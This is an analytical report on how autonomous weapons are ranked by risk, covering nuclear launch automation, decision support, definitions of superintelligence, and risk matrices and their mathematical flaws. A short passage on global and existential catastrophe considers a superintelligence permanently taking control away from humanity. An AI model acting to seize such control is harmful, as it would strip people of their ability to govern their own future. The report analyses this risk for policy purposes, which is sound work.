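# Nuclear autonomy and superintelligence in rankings of autonomous weapons risk

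## What is being ranked, and who ranks it this way?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Examples range from a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles to, at least in principle, a computer that could start a nuclear war. Analysts have tried to rank these weapons by how dangerous they are, and one ranking puts defensive gun turrets at the bottom and machine-controlled nuclear weapons at the top. A further claim places one form of military automation, superintelligence, above even those nuclear weapons. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields.

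The lower part of this ordering comes from *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, a Brookings essay by Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on unconventional weapons. Kallenborn suggested tiers for autonomous weapons modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sorts chemicals into three schedules by their history as weapons and their civilian uses, and restricts each one differently. Naval turrets that defend against missiles would probably carry the lowest risk. Offensive weapons that use machine learning to target people would go in a higher tier. Autonomous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would carry the highest risk, and in Kallenborn's view nobody should ever use them.

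Kallenborn named two criteria: how much an error would harm civilians, and how likely an error is. The likelihood depends on what the weapon senses, how it processes the signal and what kind of decision follows. A ship's turret is low risk on both criteria because a missile coming in low over open water resembles few other things, and few civilians are nearby. A machine-learning weapon that targets people is high risk on both. Fog, tree branches or an unexpected color can disrupt its target recognition, and Kallenborn mentions an advanced vision system that mistook an apple for an iPod because of a sticky note. The potential harm alone puts nuclear weapons in the top tier. Kallenborn did not estimate how often an autonomous nuclear weapon would err, or attach numbers to the other tiers.

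He had a diplomatic purpose, since tiers would let governments restrict the worst weapons without asking navies to give up the guns that protect their ships. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) counted 30 countries in favor of a ban and accused the United States and Russia of jointly blocking any talk of a binding one. Some campaigners want to ban every autonomous weapon, while the International Committee of the Red Cross has concentrated on unpredictable ones. States are due to vote at the end of 2026 on whether to continue the UN work. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that a "ban or bust" attitude obscures points on which states may already agree.

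A scale built for treaty-making only has to separate the weapons governments should forbid from those they can tolerate, so it can leave the weapons in its top tier unranked. Kallenborn's top tier includes both a drone that sprays nerve agent and a nuclear missile, without ranking one above the other. Putting nuclear weapons alone at the top therefore goes beyond the essay. So does assigning a rank to drone swarms, many drones acting together as one weapon, which Kallenborn considers a new weapon of mass destruction but did not assign to a tier.

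The superintelligence claim is a bigger step, because Kallenborn's tiers don't include superintelligence. The nearest phrase in the Brookings essay describes programs that beat champions at chess and Go, which Kallenborn considers far from general human-level intelligence. *Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons* (Kallenborn, 2022), an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, opens with the warning that if AI controlled nuclear weapons, "all of us could be dead." That warning is about how bad the outcome could be, and it doesn't compare nuclear weapons with anything else.

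Other writers come closer to the comparison. Zweibelson, who directs a strategy group at US Space Command, urges military leaders to see the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in every area) as an existential contest over the future of civilization rather than an extension of existing arms races. This places AGI above the weapons from earlier races, including nuclear weapons, but it ranks a competition between states, not a weapon. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, count the use of AI in nuclear command among the most consequential effects AI could have on the world.

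The ranking also depends on the question being asked. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons deserve more attention than they get beside superintelligence, because the danger from them requires fewer assumptions about future technology. Someone could accept this argument about likelihood and evidence and still think superintelligence would be the worse outcome. In *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications* (2022), Ruhl prioritizes strategic dangers such as great-power war over the humanitarian harms that dominate public debate. On that view, the main danger of a conventional weapon can be the larger war it might set off, which Kallenborn's criteria, centered on civilians and error, don't directly measure.

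### Autonomy and the person in charge

A weapon can be autonomous without AI. Kallenborn defines autonomy as a machine operating without human control, which requires only a sensor, a way to process what the sensor detects, and a means of setting off the payload. A landmine meets this definition. In the American Civil War, Confederate forces laid sheet-iron mines that exploded under a soldier's weight, and no person chose the victim. Machine learning widens the range of things a weapon can respond to, from pressure or a radar signal to the shape of a human body.

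The role left to people matters more for risk. Military writers call the arrangement "in the loop" when a person must approve each attack, "on the loop" when the machine attacks unless a person vetoes it, and "out of the loop" when no person is involved. The definition of an autonomous weapon excludes weapons that need approval for each attack but includes those subject only to a veto, because they attack if nobody intervenes.

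A single machine can move between these arrangements. The SGR-A1, a gun turret that South Korea has deployed along its border with North Korea, reportedly has an optional fully autonomous mode. It is defensive, but it guards a land border against people, whereas the turrets in Kallenborn's lowest tier shoot at missiles over the sea. By Kallenborn's own criteria the two should not share a tier, so the claim that defensive turrets are the safest is true of only some of them.

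An operator may also have a veto but too little time to use it on individual shots. According to Kallenborn, people take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, while a German system that protects vehicles against rocket-propelled grenades can respond in less than one millisecond. The operator's real decision is therefore when and where to switch the system on.

### Three forms of nuclear autonomy

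Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, notes that automation and basic AI have been in nuclear weapons systems for decades. An analysis in War on the Rocks describes the result as automation without autonomy, meaning that machines carry out fixed procedures while people make the choices that call for judgment.

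Nuclear autonomy means machine control over some part of nuclear use, and the part makes a great difference.

The strongest form of nuclear autonomy is automated launch, in which a machine can start a nuclear strike without a person approving it. The usual example is Perimeter, a Soviet "dead hand" system meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership in Moscow. *Don't fear AI in war, fear autonomous weapons*, a column in West Hawaii Today, calls Perimeter fully automated and raises concern about what a malfunction would do. In other accounts, a small crew of officers in a bunker carries out the last step. If those accounts are right, Perimeter automates the authorization but people still carry out the launch, so it isn't automated launch in the strict sense.

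A second possibility is an autonomous delivery vehicle, an uncrewed craft that carries a nuclear weapon and navigates by itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Nuke scientists warn AI control could lead to Terminator-style nuke war* relays a report that Russia may be building AI into Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo under development. Leaders could own such a weapon and still keep the decision to attack to themselves. Ballistic missiles already steer themselves after launch, but a state could send an uncrewed torpedo or aircraft on patrol before anyone had decided to use it, with nobody on board to notice a fault or refuse an order. The dangers are hacking, loss of control and a misjudgment far from any supervisor.

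In the remaining form, machine warning and advice, people keep the formal decision, but software shapes what they know when they make it. Sensors and programs provide decision support by detecting a possible attack, interpreting the data or recommending a response. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) credits AI with faster pattern recognition, which could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. The same software could also report an attack that isn't happening, and leaders might believe it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

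Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* treats these mechanisms separately. If leaders delegate launch authority to an AI, a brittle system may launch when its owners would not want it to. If AI degrades the information that reaches leaders, they may order a launch that they would have rejected if fully informed. An incident involving conventional autonomous weapons could also escalate to nuclear war. This last pathway is a nuclear risk but does not involve nuclear autonomy, because no machine controls any part of the nuclear arsenal.

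Writers easily switch between the forms. Kallenborn's top tier refers to autonomous nuclear weapons, which most naturally suggests a delivery vehicle that picks its own target. But the example in Kallenborn's essay for the Bulletin is automated launch. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed a false alarm, whereas a machine programmed to respond would have launched missiles. Public discussion is even less precise. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, fear of "the incorporation of AI into nuclear decision-making" helped move the Bulletin's Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026. That phrase applies equally well to a computer with launch authority and a program that sorts satellite images.

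In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over nuclear weapons, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites as a sign of shared interest in avoiding accidental war. This diplomatic promise has the same gap, because a government could honor it and still let software decide which warnings reach its president. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that none of the main efforts to reduce military AI risk deals adequately with decision support. Lin (2025) prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they direct attention to what the person is supposed to do, and adds that judging the risks of AI in nuclear command requires looking at the country's forces, doctrine and priorities.

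Hruby and Miller conclude in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems* that AI in these systems is neither all good nor all bad, and that analysts have to consider the specific application. Depp and Scharre think well-designed AI could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning and helping a country's forces survive a first strike. The case for ranking nuclear autonomy above every other autonomous weapon is therefore most convincing for automated launch and much weaker for warning software, some of which might make the world safer.

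### Two meanings of superintelligence

The term for the top rung, superintelligence, is also defined inconsistently. Technically, it means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that developers' definitions vary but that the word typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, told The Washington Times (2025) that it means AI "smarter than all people at basically all things." Both descriptions require breadth, so a program that plays perfect chess and does nothing else doesn't qualify.

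The US government has used "superintelligence" differently since September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence." Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the new term means exactly what "artificial intelligence" already meant in federal law, and that only Congress can change the statutory definition. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

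"Super Intelligence" in the government's sense includes the image classifier in a gun turret and a program that sorts radar data for a missile-warning center. A federal document about "SI" in nuclear command might therefore describe only decision support. Anyone who took the term in its technical sense would put that software at the top of the ranking, when it belongs with the mildest form of nuclear autonomy. In the rest of this report, "superintelligence" has only its technical meaning.

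Superintelligence is an odd thing to rank beside weapons such as turrets and torpedoes, because it is a level of ability rather than a device with a payload. An AI at that level might run a weapon, advise a general or have no military role at all.

### Global and existential catastrophe

Comparisons between the highest-ranked risks depend on how bad the worst outcomes are, but writers often use one word for both global and existential catastrophes. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilization worldwide, but recovery is possible. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could happen with people still alive, for example if they lost control of their future and could not regain it.

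Concern about disasters on this scale goes back to the atomic bomb. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons, computers and people*, write that human technology has been capable of causing global catastrophe since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Writers still use the word "existential" inconsistently. The Nation (2023) uses it broadly, to cover the collapse of civilization as well as extinction, when describing how OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman sees the risk from superintelligence. The West Hawaii Today columnist calls the stakes of nuclear weapons self-evidently existential, and Kallenborn's line about everyone being dead implies the same.

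Whether superintelligence is a more severe hazard than nuclear autonomy depends on whether a nuclear war could end the human species. A nuclear war could kill billions of people and leave survivors who rebuild over centuries, which would make it a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If that is the more likely result, a superintelligence that permanently took control away from humanity would be worse, even if it killed fewer people at first. If a nuclear war could really cause human extinction, the two hazards would be about equally severe, and any ranking would have to depend on how likely each is.

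## What criteria are used to rank autonomous weapons?

Nearly every ranking of autonomous weapons relies on severity (how much harm follows if something goes wrong) and likelihood (how probable that is). Kallenborn's tiers use little else. Other analysts also consider how many people are exposed, how long it takes before a person can correct an error, whether the harm can be reversed, how predictable the weapon is, and how likely many copies are to fail together. A weapon can be high-risk on one criterion and low-risk on another, so its rank depends partly on which criteria an analyst chooses.

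There is no agreed way to combine these criteria. In *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, Shanahan (2024) reported finding no formal risk scheme for military AI in any country and proposed one with five levels. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, was the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI center. The top level is for weapons that most states think nobody should develop or use, and the standard example is AI that replaces human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. Below it come high-risk weapons, medium-risk weapons, decision support connected to combat, and finally software for jobs such as personnel and finance. Shanahan places a weapon by its lethality, degree of autonomy, offensive or defensive purpose, reversibility, destructive potential, and whether it belongs to a swarm. A fully autonomous lethal weapon might be rated high risk and a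 purely defensive one medium.

This scheme agrees with Kallenborn's tiers on which weapons rank highest and lowest. Its treatment of decision support is odder, because Shanahan separates software from weapons before considering how much harm either could do. Software that warns a president of incoming missiles would apparently fall in the fourth level, below a defensive gun, even though a false warning might lead to nuclear war.

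Maathuis (2025), in *Risks and Control Measures for Building Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still calls for standardized methods of assessing the risks of autonomous weapons. A Norwegian-based project to develop such methods, PRIO's *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*, runs until June 2028.

### Severity, exposure and likelihood

To rank weapons by severity, an analyst has to decide which harms to count. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, counts operational outcomes such as civilian casualties and soldiers killed by their own side. On that measure, Lewis judges the risk from common fears about military AI to be low, including the fear that AI will destroy the world. That judgment was based partly on the state of the technology in 2018, and AI has advanced greatly since then. The choice of measure matters too, because records of battlefield casualties can't include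 a catastrophe that has never happened. Lewis cites the oil company BP as an organization that watched the wrong risk. BP made its employees put lids on their coffee cups while walking, and within three years its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.

The number of people exposed depends on the setting as well as the weapon. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares a self-driving car on a closed track with one on a crowded city street, where the same fault is far more dangerous. A gun that fires on anything approaching a warship would likewise be much more dangerous beside a road. Exposure also limits severity, since a weapon can't kill more people than its effects can reach.

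Risk also grows with the number of occasions on which a weapon could make a mistake. Suppose a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces each time it meets them. Scharre points out that a policymaker might reasonably consider this safe. But a Pentagon advisory board counted potential encounters between the Patriot air defense system and friendly forces in the millions, and at that scale the same error rate would produce hundreds of attacks on the weapon's own side in a major campaign. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* encounters is

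1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance of an error each time. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one error reaches about 63% after 10,000 encounters. For automated launch, the encounters that count are the occasions when sensors pick up something that resembles an attack. These are much rarer than a Patriot's encounters with friendly aircraft, but a single error could be enough.

Likelihood is usually the hardest criterion to estimate. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. NASA lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers were probably closer. The estimates differed by a factor of 1,000 even though both groups worked on the same shuttle and it had already flown. There is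 no comparable operating record for an automated nuclear launch system.

### Expected harm

The simplest way to combine severity and likelihood is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × harm

An accident with an anti-aircraft gun in South Africa killed 9 people. One published estimate is that a nuclear war could kill 5 billion, including deaths from famine. If a typical turret accident killed 9 people and a nuclear war killed 5 billion, turret accidents would have to be about 556 million times as frequent as nuclear wars to do equal expected harm.

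If one such turret accident happened every year, nuclear war would do more expected harm unless its annual probability were below about 1 in 556 million. With 100 accidents a year, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 5.6 million. Nobody has evidence that could support a probability that low. Large errors in the casualty figures would make little difference, since a nuclear war that killed only 50 million people would still cause as many deaths as over 5 million turret accidents.

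This calculation compares turret accidents with nuclear war, however, and most of the risk of nuclear war exists without any automation. A ranking of autonomous weapons needs to isolate what autonomy adds:

added harm = (probability with automation − probability without it) × harm

If automating launch raised the annual chance of nuclear war from 1% to 1.01%, and such a war killed 5 billion people, automation would add 500,000 expected deaths a year. If it lowered the chance by the same amount, it would prevent 500,000 expected deaths a year. Because a nuclear war would kill so many people, a tiny change in its probability outweighs any plausible number of turret accidents, but whether automation raises or lowers that probability matters just as much.

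Expected harm also doesn't show whether the probability used to calculate it came from thousands of tests or from a guess. It gives the same score to frequent small accidents and to one rare disaster if their average toll is the same. This matters when one mistake can continue for hours or affect a whole fleet.

### The time before a person regains control

Scharre's report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is about how much damage an autonomous weapon can do after it starts to fail. People control such a weapon by predicting what it will do, so that they use it only where it works, and by correcting it when the prediction is wrong. Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself.

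Damage potential starts with what Scharre calls inherent hazard, the harm that could follow if the weapon does its task wrongly. A 2,000-pound bomb has more of it than a taser. The total then depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a person takes to intervene. Scharre doesn't write this as an equation, but a simplified version would be

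damage = harm per attack × the smaller of (attack rate × time to correction) and (shots carried)

A drone might carry six missiles and attack a target every two minutes. If its targeting fails and the operator needs 15 minutes to stop it, the drone will fire all six. If a drone with the same targeting software needed the operator's approval for every attack, it might fire one missile at the wrong target, and the operator could then refuse permission for the rest.

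Scharre makes the same point by comparing weapons that attack enemy radars. These weapons could share the same sensor and targeting software and still pose very different risks. The HARM is a missile that pilots fire at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy is a drone that can circle for more than two and a half hours, searching a wide area for radars, and then crashes into one. If both had the same flaw and mistook civilian objects for radars, the Harpy would be more likely to find a wrong target because it searches more ground for longer, but it could still destroy only one. A hypothetical reusable drone with several missiles could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and hit many wrong targets, unless a person had to approve each strike.

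The time to correction is often longer than it appears, because operators must notice and understand a failure before they can fix it. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where the crucial early failures happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a pressure valve was stuck open. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that the operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings didn't fit their idea of how the plant worked. The paper also warns that backup systems can make accidents more likely, since each one adds parts that can interact unexpectedly.

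A machine with authority over a missile force could launch every missile because of one error, and a person who noticed the error a minute later would be too late to stop them. Someone would have to catch the error before launch, but automated launch removes the approval step at which a person could do so.

### Failures across many copies

Scharre asks militaries to consider the combined damage potential of every weapon of a type that is operating at one time. These weapons run identical software, so a flaw or a successful hack would probably affect all of them at once. Thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same moment.

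Expected harm alone does not distinguish independent failures from failures with a shared cause. Suppose a military sends out 1,000 drones, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target on a mission. If the failures are independent, about one drone will go wrong on a typical mission, and almost never more than a handful. If all the failures come from a shared flaw, 999 missions out of 1,000 will pass without error, and on the remaining mission all 1,000 drones will attack the wrong targets. Both cases average one failure per mission, but a government can apologize for one accidental attack, while a thousand simultaneous attacks could look like the start of a war.

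This criterion raises the rank of drone swarms and other weapons that militaries buy in large numbers. Scharre expects autonomous weapons to have a lower inherent hazard than nuclear weapons, but warns that this may lead militaries to assume that precise weapons need no special precautions. Many small hazards could still add up to a large one if the weapons share a flaw.

### Irreversibility

Irreversibility is easy to confuse with correction time, which is how long people need to regain control. Irreversibility concerns what they can still achieve after that. Operators may be unable to recall a Harpy in flight, but it can hit only one target. They can't recall a ballistic missile either, and a nuclear launch could bring retaliation before anyone can explain the error.

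Irreversibility also applies to the harm itself, and distinguishes existential catastrophes from global ones. A catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would have nearly the same death toll as one that killed everyone, so an analyst who ranks by deaths would rank them almost equally. An analyst who gives irreversibility a large weight would rank extinction much higher.

### Predictability and the law

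The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) ranks weapons by whether anyone can use them lawfully. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish between fighters and civilians, and a commander can't do this without knowing what a weapon will hit. An ICRC working paper (2019) attributes the problem to the user's uncertainty about the specific target and about the time and place of the attack. In 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, notably because of their indiscriminate effects. ICRC (2026) repeats the recommendation and extends the wording to cover how the weapon functions as well as its effects.

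The number of people a weapon can kill does not determine whether it is banned. The ICRC cites the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers as successful prohibitions. Neither weapon could kill on the scale of ordinary artillery, which remains legal. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest. Under these rules, a small drone that uses machine learning to hunt soldiers would be prohibited, while a naval gun that shoots down missiles could remain in service under restrictions.

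Nuclear autonomy fits this scale badly. A launch computer with a few fixed rules and preset targets might be more predictable than the drone. Its owners would know where the missiles would go and what the explosions would do, and would be uncertain mainly about when it would launch. The ICRC opposes nuclear weapons on other humanitarian grounds, but a ranking based on predictability alone wouldn't put the computer at the top.

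Applying the criterion is also difficult because weapons don't divide neatly into predictable and unpredictable. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues describe a spectrum between the two and argue that a very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if its effects were negligible. Scharre thinks "unpredictable" is often the wrong word. A complex weapon may behave well in most conditions, but nobody can test it in all of them, so its users don't know where its limits lie. UNIDIR also observes that a commander may not want a weapon to be too predictable, in case the enemy learns to counter it.

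Governments haven't yet decided whether to adopt the ICRC's standard. On November 21, 2026, countries at the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted the result and repeated its call to ban unpredictable weapons. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains that the talks work by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

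### A framework that combines the criteria

In a 2025 article in the journal *Digital Society*, Blanchard and colleagues also make one of the most complete attempts to combine these criteria. Their assessment method has four steps, and its structure is adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science.

It begins with the causes of risk, which the framework sorts into four groups:

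- **Hazard** is whatever could cause harm. For an autonomous weapon this includes its payload, range, degree of autonomy and ability to learn, as well as weaknesses such as poor target recognition.
- **Exposure** is everything within reach of the hazard. Civilians and soldiers belong here, and so do bridges, groundwater and data systems. The framework even includes legal principles that an attack might violate.
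- **Vulnerability** is what makes those people and things easy to harm. Some civilians can't leave a war zone, and some depend on medical devices that an attack could disrupt.
- **Response** is what people have done to reduce the risk, for instance with geographic limits, remote shutdown, outside audits or clear rules on liability.

The causes can add up, reinforce one another or set off a chain reaction. Outside pressures count too, such as a political crisis that leads a government to deploy a weapon before testing it fully. Regulation can also create risks, for example by blocking a weapon that would have spared civilians. All four groups affect severity, while likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response.

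An analyst then places the weapon in a risk matrix, a table of severity against likelihood. Blanchard and colleagues use five levels of each and give every combination one of four ratings.

| Severity | Likelihood 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
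| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The next step adjusts the result for the quality of the evidence. Strong evidence means relevant data, sound assumptions, accurate models and agreement among experts. Weak evidence can move a hazard one column to the right, into the next range of likelihood. For example, if an analyst puts a weapon's likelihood of attacking the wrong target below 0.20 but has only weak evidence, the risk may deserve the same rating as one with a likelihood of 0.20 to 0.40 and strong evidence.

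Finally, the framework considers how much risk a community is willing to accept, which Blanchard and colleagues call its risk appetite. They suggest a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which in simplified notation is

W = (I × A) ÷ (C × B)

Here *I* is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as the protection of civilians, and *A* is how much the community values that principle in general. *C* is how important the weapon is to a competing interest such as national security or deterrence, and *B* is how much the community values that interest in general. A high result favors protecting the principle, so it means a low tolerance for risk. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers because any choice could look arbitrary, but made-up values show how the formula works. If *A* and *B* are equal, an interference of 4 and a military importance of 2 give a result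 of 2, which favors strict limits. A government that rates the military importance at 16 gets 0.25 and can justify the weapon. The result therefore depends heavily on whose values are used. Blanchard and colleagues would ideally use those of the international community, but they admit that this community is hard to define.

### Testing the table on nuclear launch

The early steps of this framework work well for nuclear autonomy. An automated launch system would have the largest payload of any weapon, expose much of the world's population, and leave little opportunity to respond after a mistake. The framework's problems with nuclear autonomy begin at the table.

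The table would give a low rating to an automated launch system with a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, because the severity is major but the likelihood is below 0.20. It would give a high rating to a drone with a 50% chance of an accident of moderate severity. If the war would kill 5 billion people and the drone accident 20, the expected deaths are 50 million for the launch system and 10 for the drone, so the lower-rated hazard is 5 million times as large.

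One cause is that the severity scale stops at "major", so an accident that kills several hundred people could share a row with a war that kills billions. The other cause is the width of the probability bands. The lowest band runs from 0 to 0.20, which puts a 19% chance of nuclear war in the same column as a one-in-a-billion chance. A launch system would be rated extreme only if it had at least a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, and no sane government would build one that dangerous.

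The table also gives no time period for its probabilities. If the launch system has a 1% chance of starting a war each year, and the yearly chances are independent, the cumulative probability passes 20% in the 23rd year. The same system's rating would therefore rise from low to high if the analyst chose a longer period.

Adjusting for weak evidence helps only a little. Nobody has good data on how often an automated launch system would fail, so an analyst could move the system one column to the right and rate it as high. That would only put it level with the drone. The last step might then undo the correction. The value of *I* in the formula depends largely on the rating from the table, so too low a rating would understate the interference. A nuclear-armed government could also give deterrence a very high value and conclude that the risk was worth taking.

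### Cox's critique of risk matrices

These faults are common to many risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed their mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Matrices can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a problem Cox calls range compression, and can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Cox also argued that nobody can sort uncertain consequences into severity levels objectively, so two people may give the same hazard opposite ratings.

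Cox proposed rules that a consistent matrix should follow. eight2late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarizes one of them, that every risk in the worst category should be larger than every risk in the best category. The autonomous weapons table can break this rule even without nuclear weapons. Suppose serious accidents are defined as killing between 100 and 1,000 people. A 19% chance of killing 1,000 people (190 expected deaths) is then rated negligible, while a 65% chance of killing 100 (65 expected deaths) is rated extreme. The same reversal is possible whenever the worst accident in the serious row is more than three times as deadly as the mildest.

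Cox's most relevant criticism concerns hazards whose severity and frequency move in opposite directions, so that the worst events are also the rarest. For these, Cox found, a matrix can be "worse than useless," meaning that a decision-maker would do better by choosing at random. For example, suppose severity and frequency are each measured from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 has one high score, so a simple matrix rates it as medium, and its risk is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 has no high score, so the matrix rates it as low, but its risk is 0.14. Under these assumptions, every hazard rated low is riskier than every hazard rated medium.

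Military automation probably follows the same broad pattern, since gun accidents are more common than nuclear wars. It is less certain how much this matters in practice. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested the problem on infections from blood transfusions in Canada, using data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). Their matrix still put the observed infections in a sensible order, although its low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They could produce the reversal that Cox predicted only by adding artificial data points based on the pattern in the real ones. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

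That result is only partly reassuring about the weapons table, because Vatanpour and colleagues used logarithmic scales, on which each step is ten times the previous one. Their frequency categories could separate a chance of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 1,000, whereas the weapons table puts both in its first column.

Blanchard and colleagues know of these criticisms and cite Cox. They call their table an initial framework, not a conclusive method, and suggest refinements such as replacing the sharp borders between categories with overlapping ones, or using continuous scales for probability and harm, with bands to show uncertainty. Researchers in other fields are trying similar changes. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), for example, proposes a consistent way to issue public warnings that starts from probabilistic forecasts of a hazard's severity.

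Continuous logarithmic scales would correct the nuclear example. The logarithm of expected harm is the logarithm of the probability plus the logarithm of the harm. In base 10, a 1% chance of 5 billion deaths scores −2 + 9.7 = 7.7, and a 50% chance of 20 deaths scores −0.3 + 1.3 = 1. An analyst unsure whether the chance of nuclear war was 1 in a million or 1 in 10 could draw a band from 5,000 to 500 million expected deaths, all of it above the drone's 10.

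## How much harm can conventional autonomous weapons do?

The South African gun accident that killed nine soldiers is often cited as an example of a robot weapon going out of control. It happened on October 12, 2007, at an army training ground in the Northern Cape, where eight anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 meters apart, firing at targets on the ground. One gun jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew started firing again, it swung left along the line of guns and fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second. The accident injured another 15 soldiers, according to the defense minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007).

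A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in the linkage to the gearbox that turns the gun, although the first press stories had described a computer out of control. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a "computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. The crews had set their guns to manual that day, which meant aiming the barrels and clamping them in place. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins and that the manufacturer had never told South Africa about a similar failure in another country. The board and the police both cleared the software. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, also quoted a defense technology executive who suspected negligence because the stops that keep such a gun from turning too far were apparently missing.

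These nine deaths show how much damage a fast-firing gun can do before anyone can react, but they don't belong in a count of people killed by autonomous weapons, because nobody had let a machine choose the target.

### Sentry guns

The closest thing to a robot guard is the sentry gun, a turret that detects people with cameras and heat sensors. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by a Swedish peace research institute, found only three models in the world. Accounts conflict on how autonomous the most famous one, South Korea's SGR-A1, is. Kallenborn reports that South Korea has deployed it along the border with an optional autonomous mode. According to SIPRI, the gun reportedly can only alert an operator, who talks to the intruder through a loudspeaker and decides whether to shoot. A spokesman for the manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, said in 2010 that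 it could not fire automatically.

SIPRI adds that South Korea had retired the SGR-A1 by 2017 and never put it in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there. The army tested it in Afghanistan and Iraq instead. But one of the news stories SIPRI cites has a headline about armed robots deployed in the zone, so the matter may not be settled. Either way, the SGR-A1 is weak evidence that states already let turrets shoot people unsupervised.

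A later South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, is a clearer case. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to detect, warn and shoot people without human help. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and order the gun to fire. The company says every customer uses that mode. The caution makes sense because these guns recognize people mainly by heat and movement and can't tell a soldier from a civilian.

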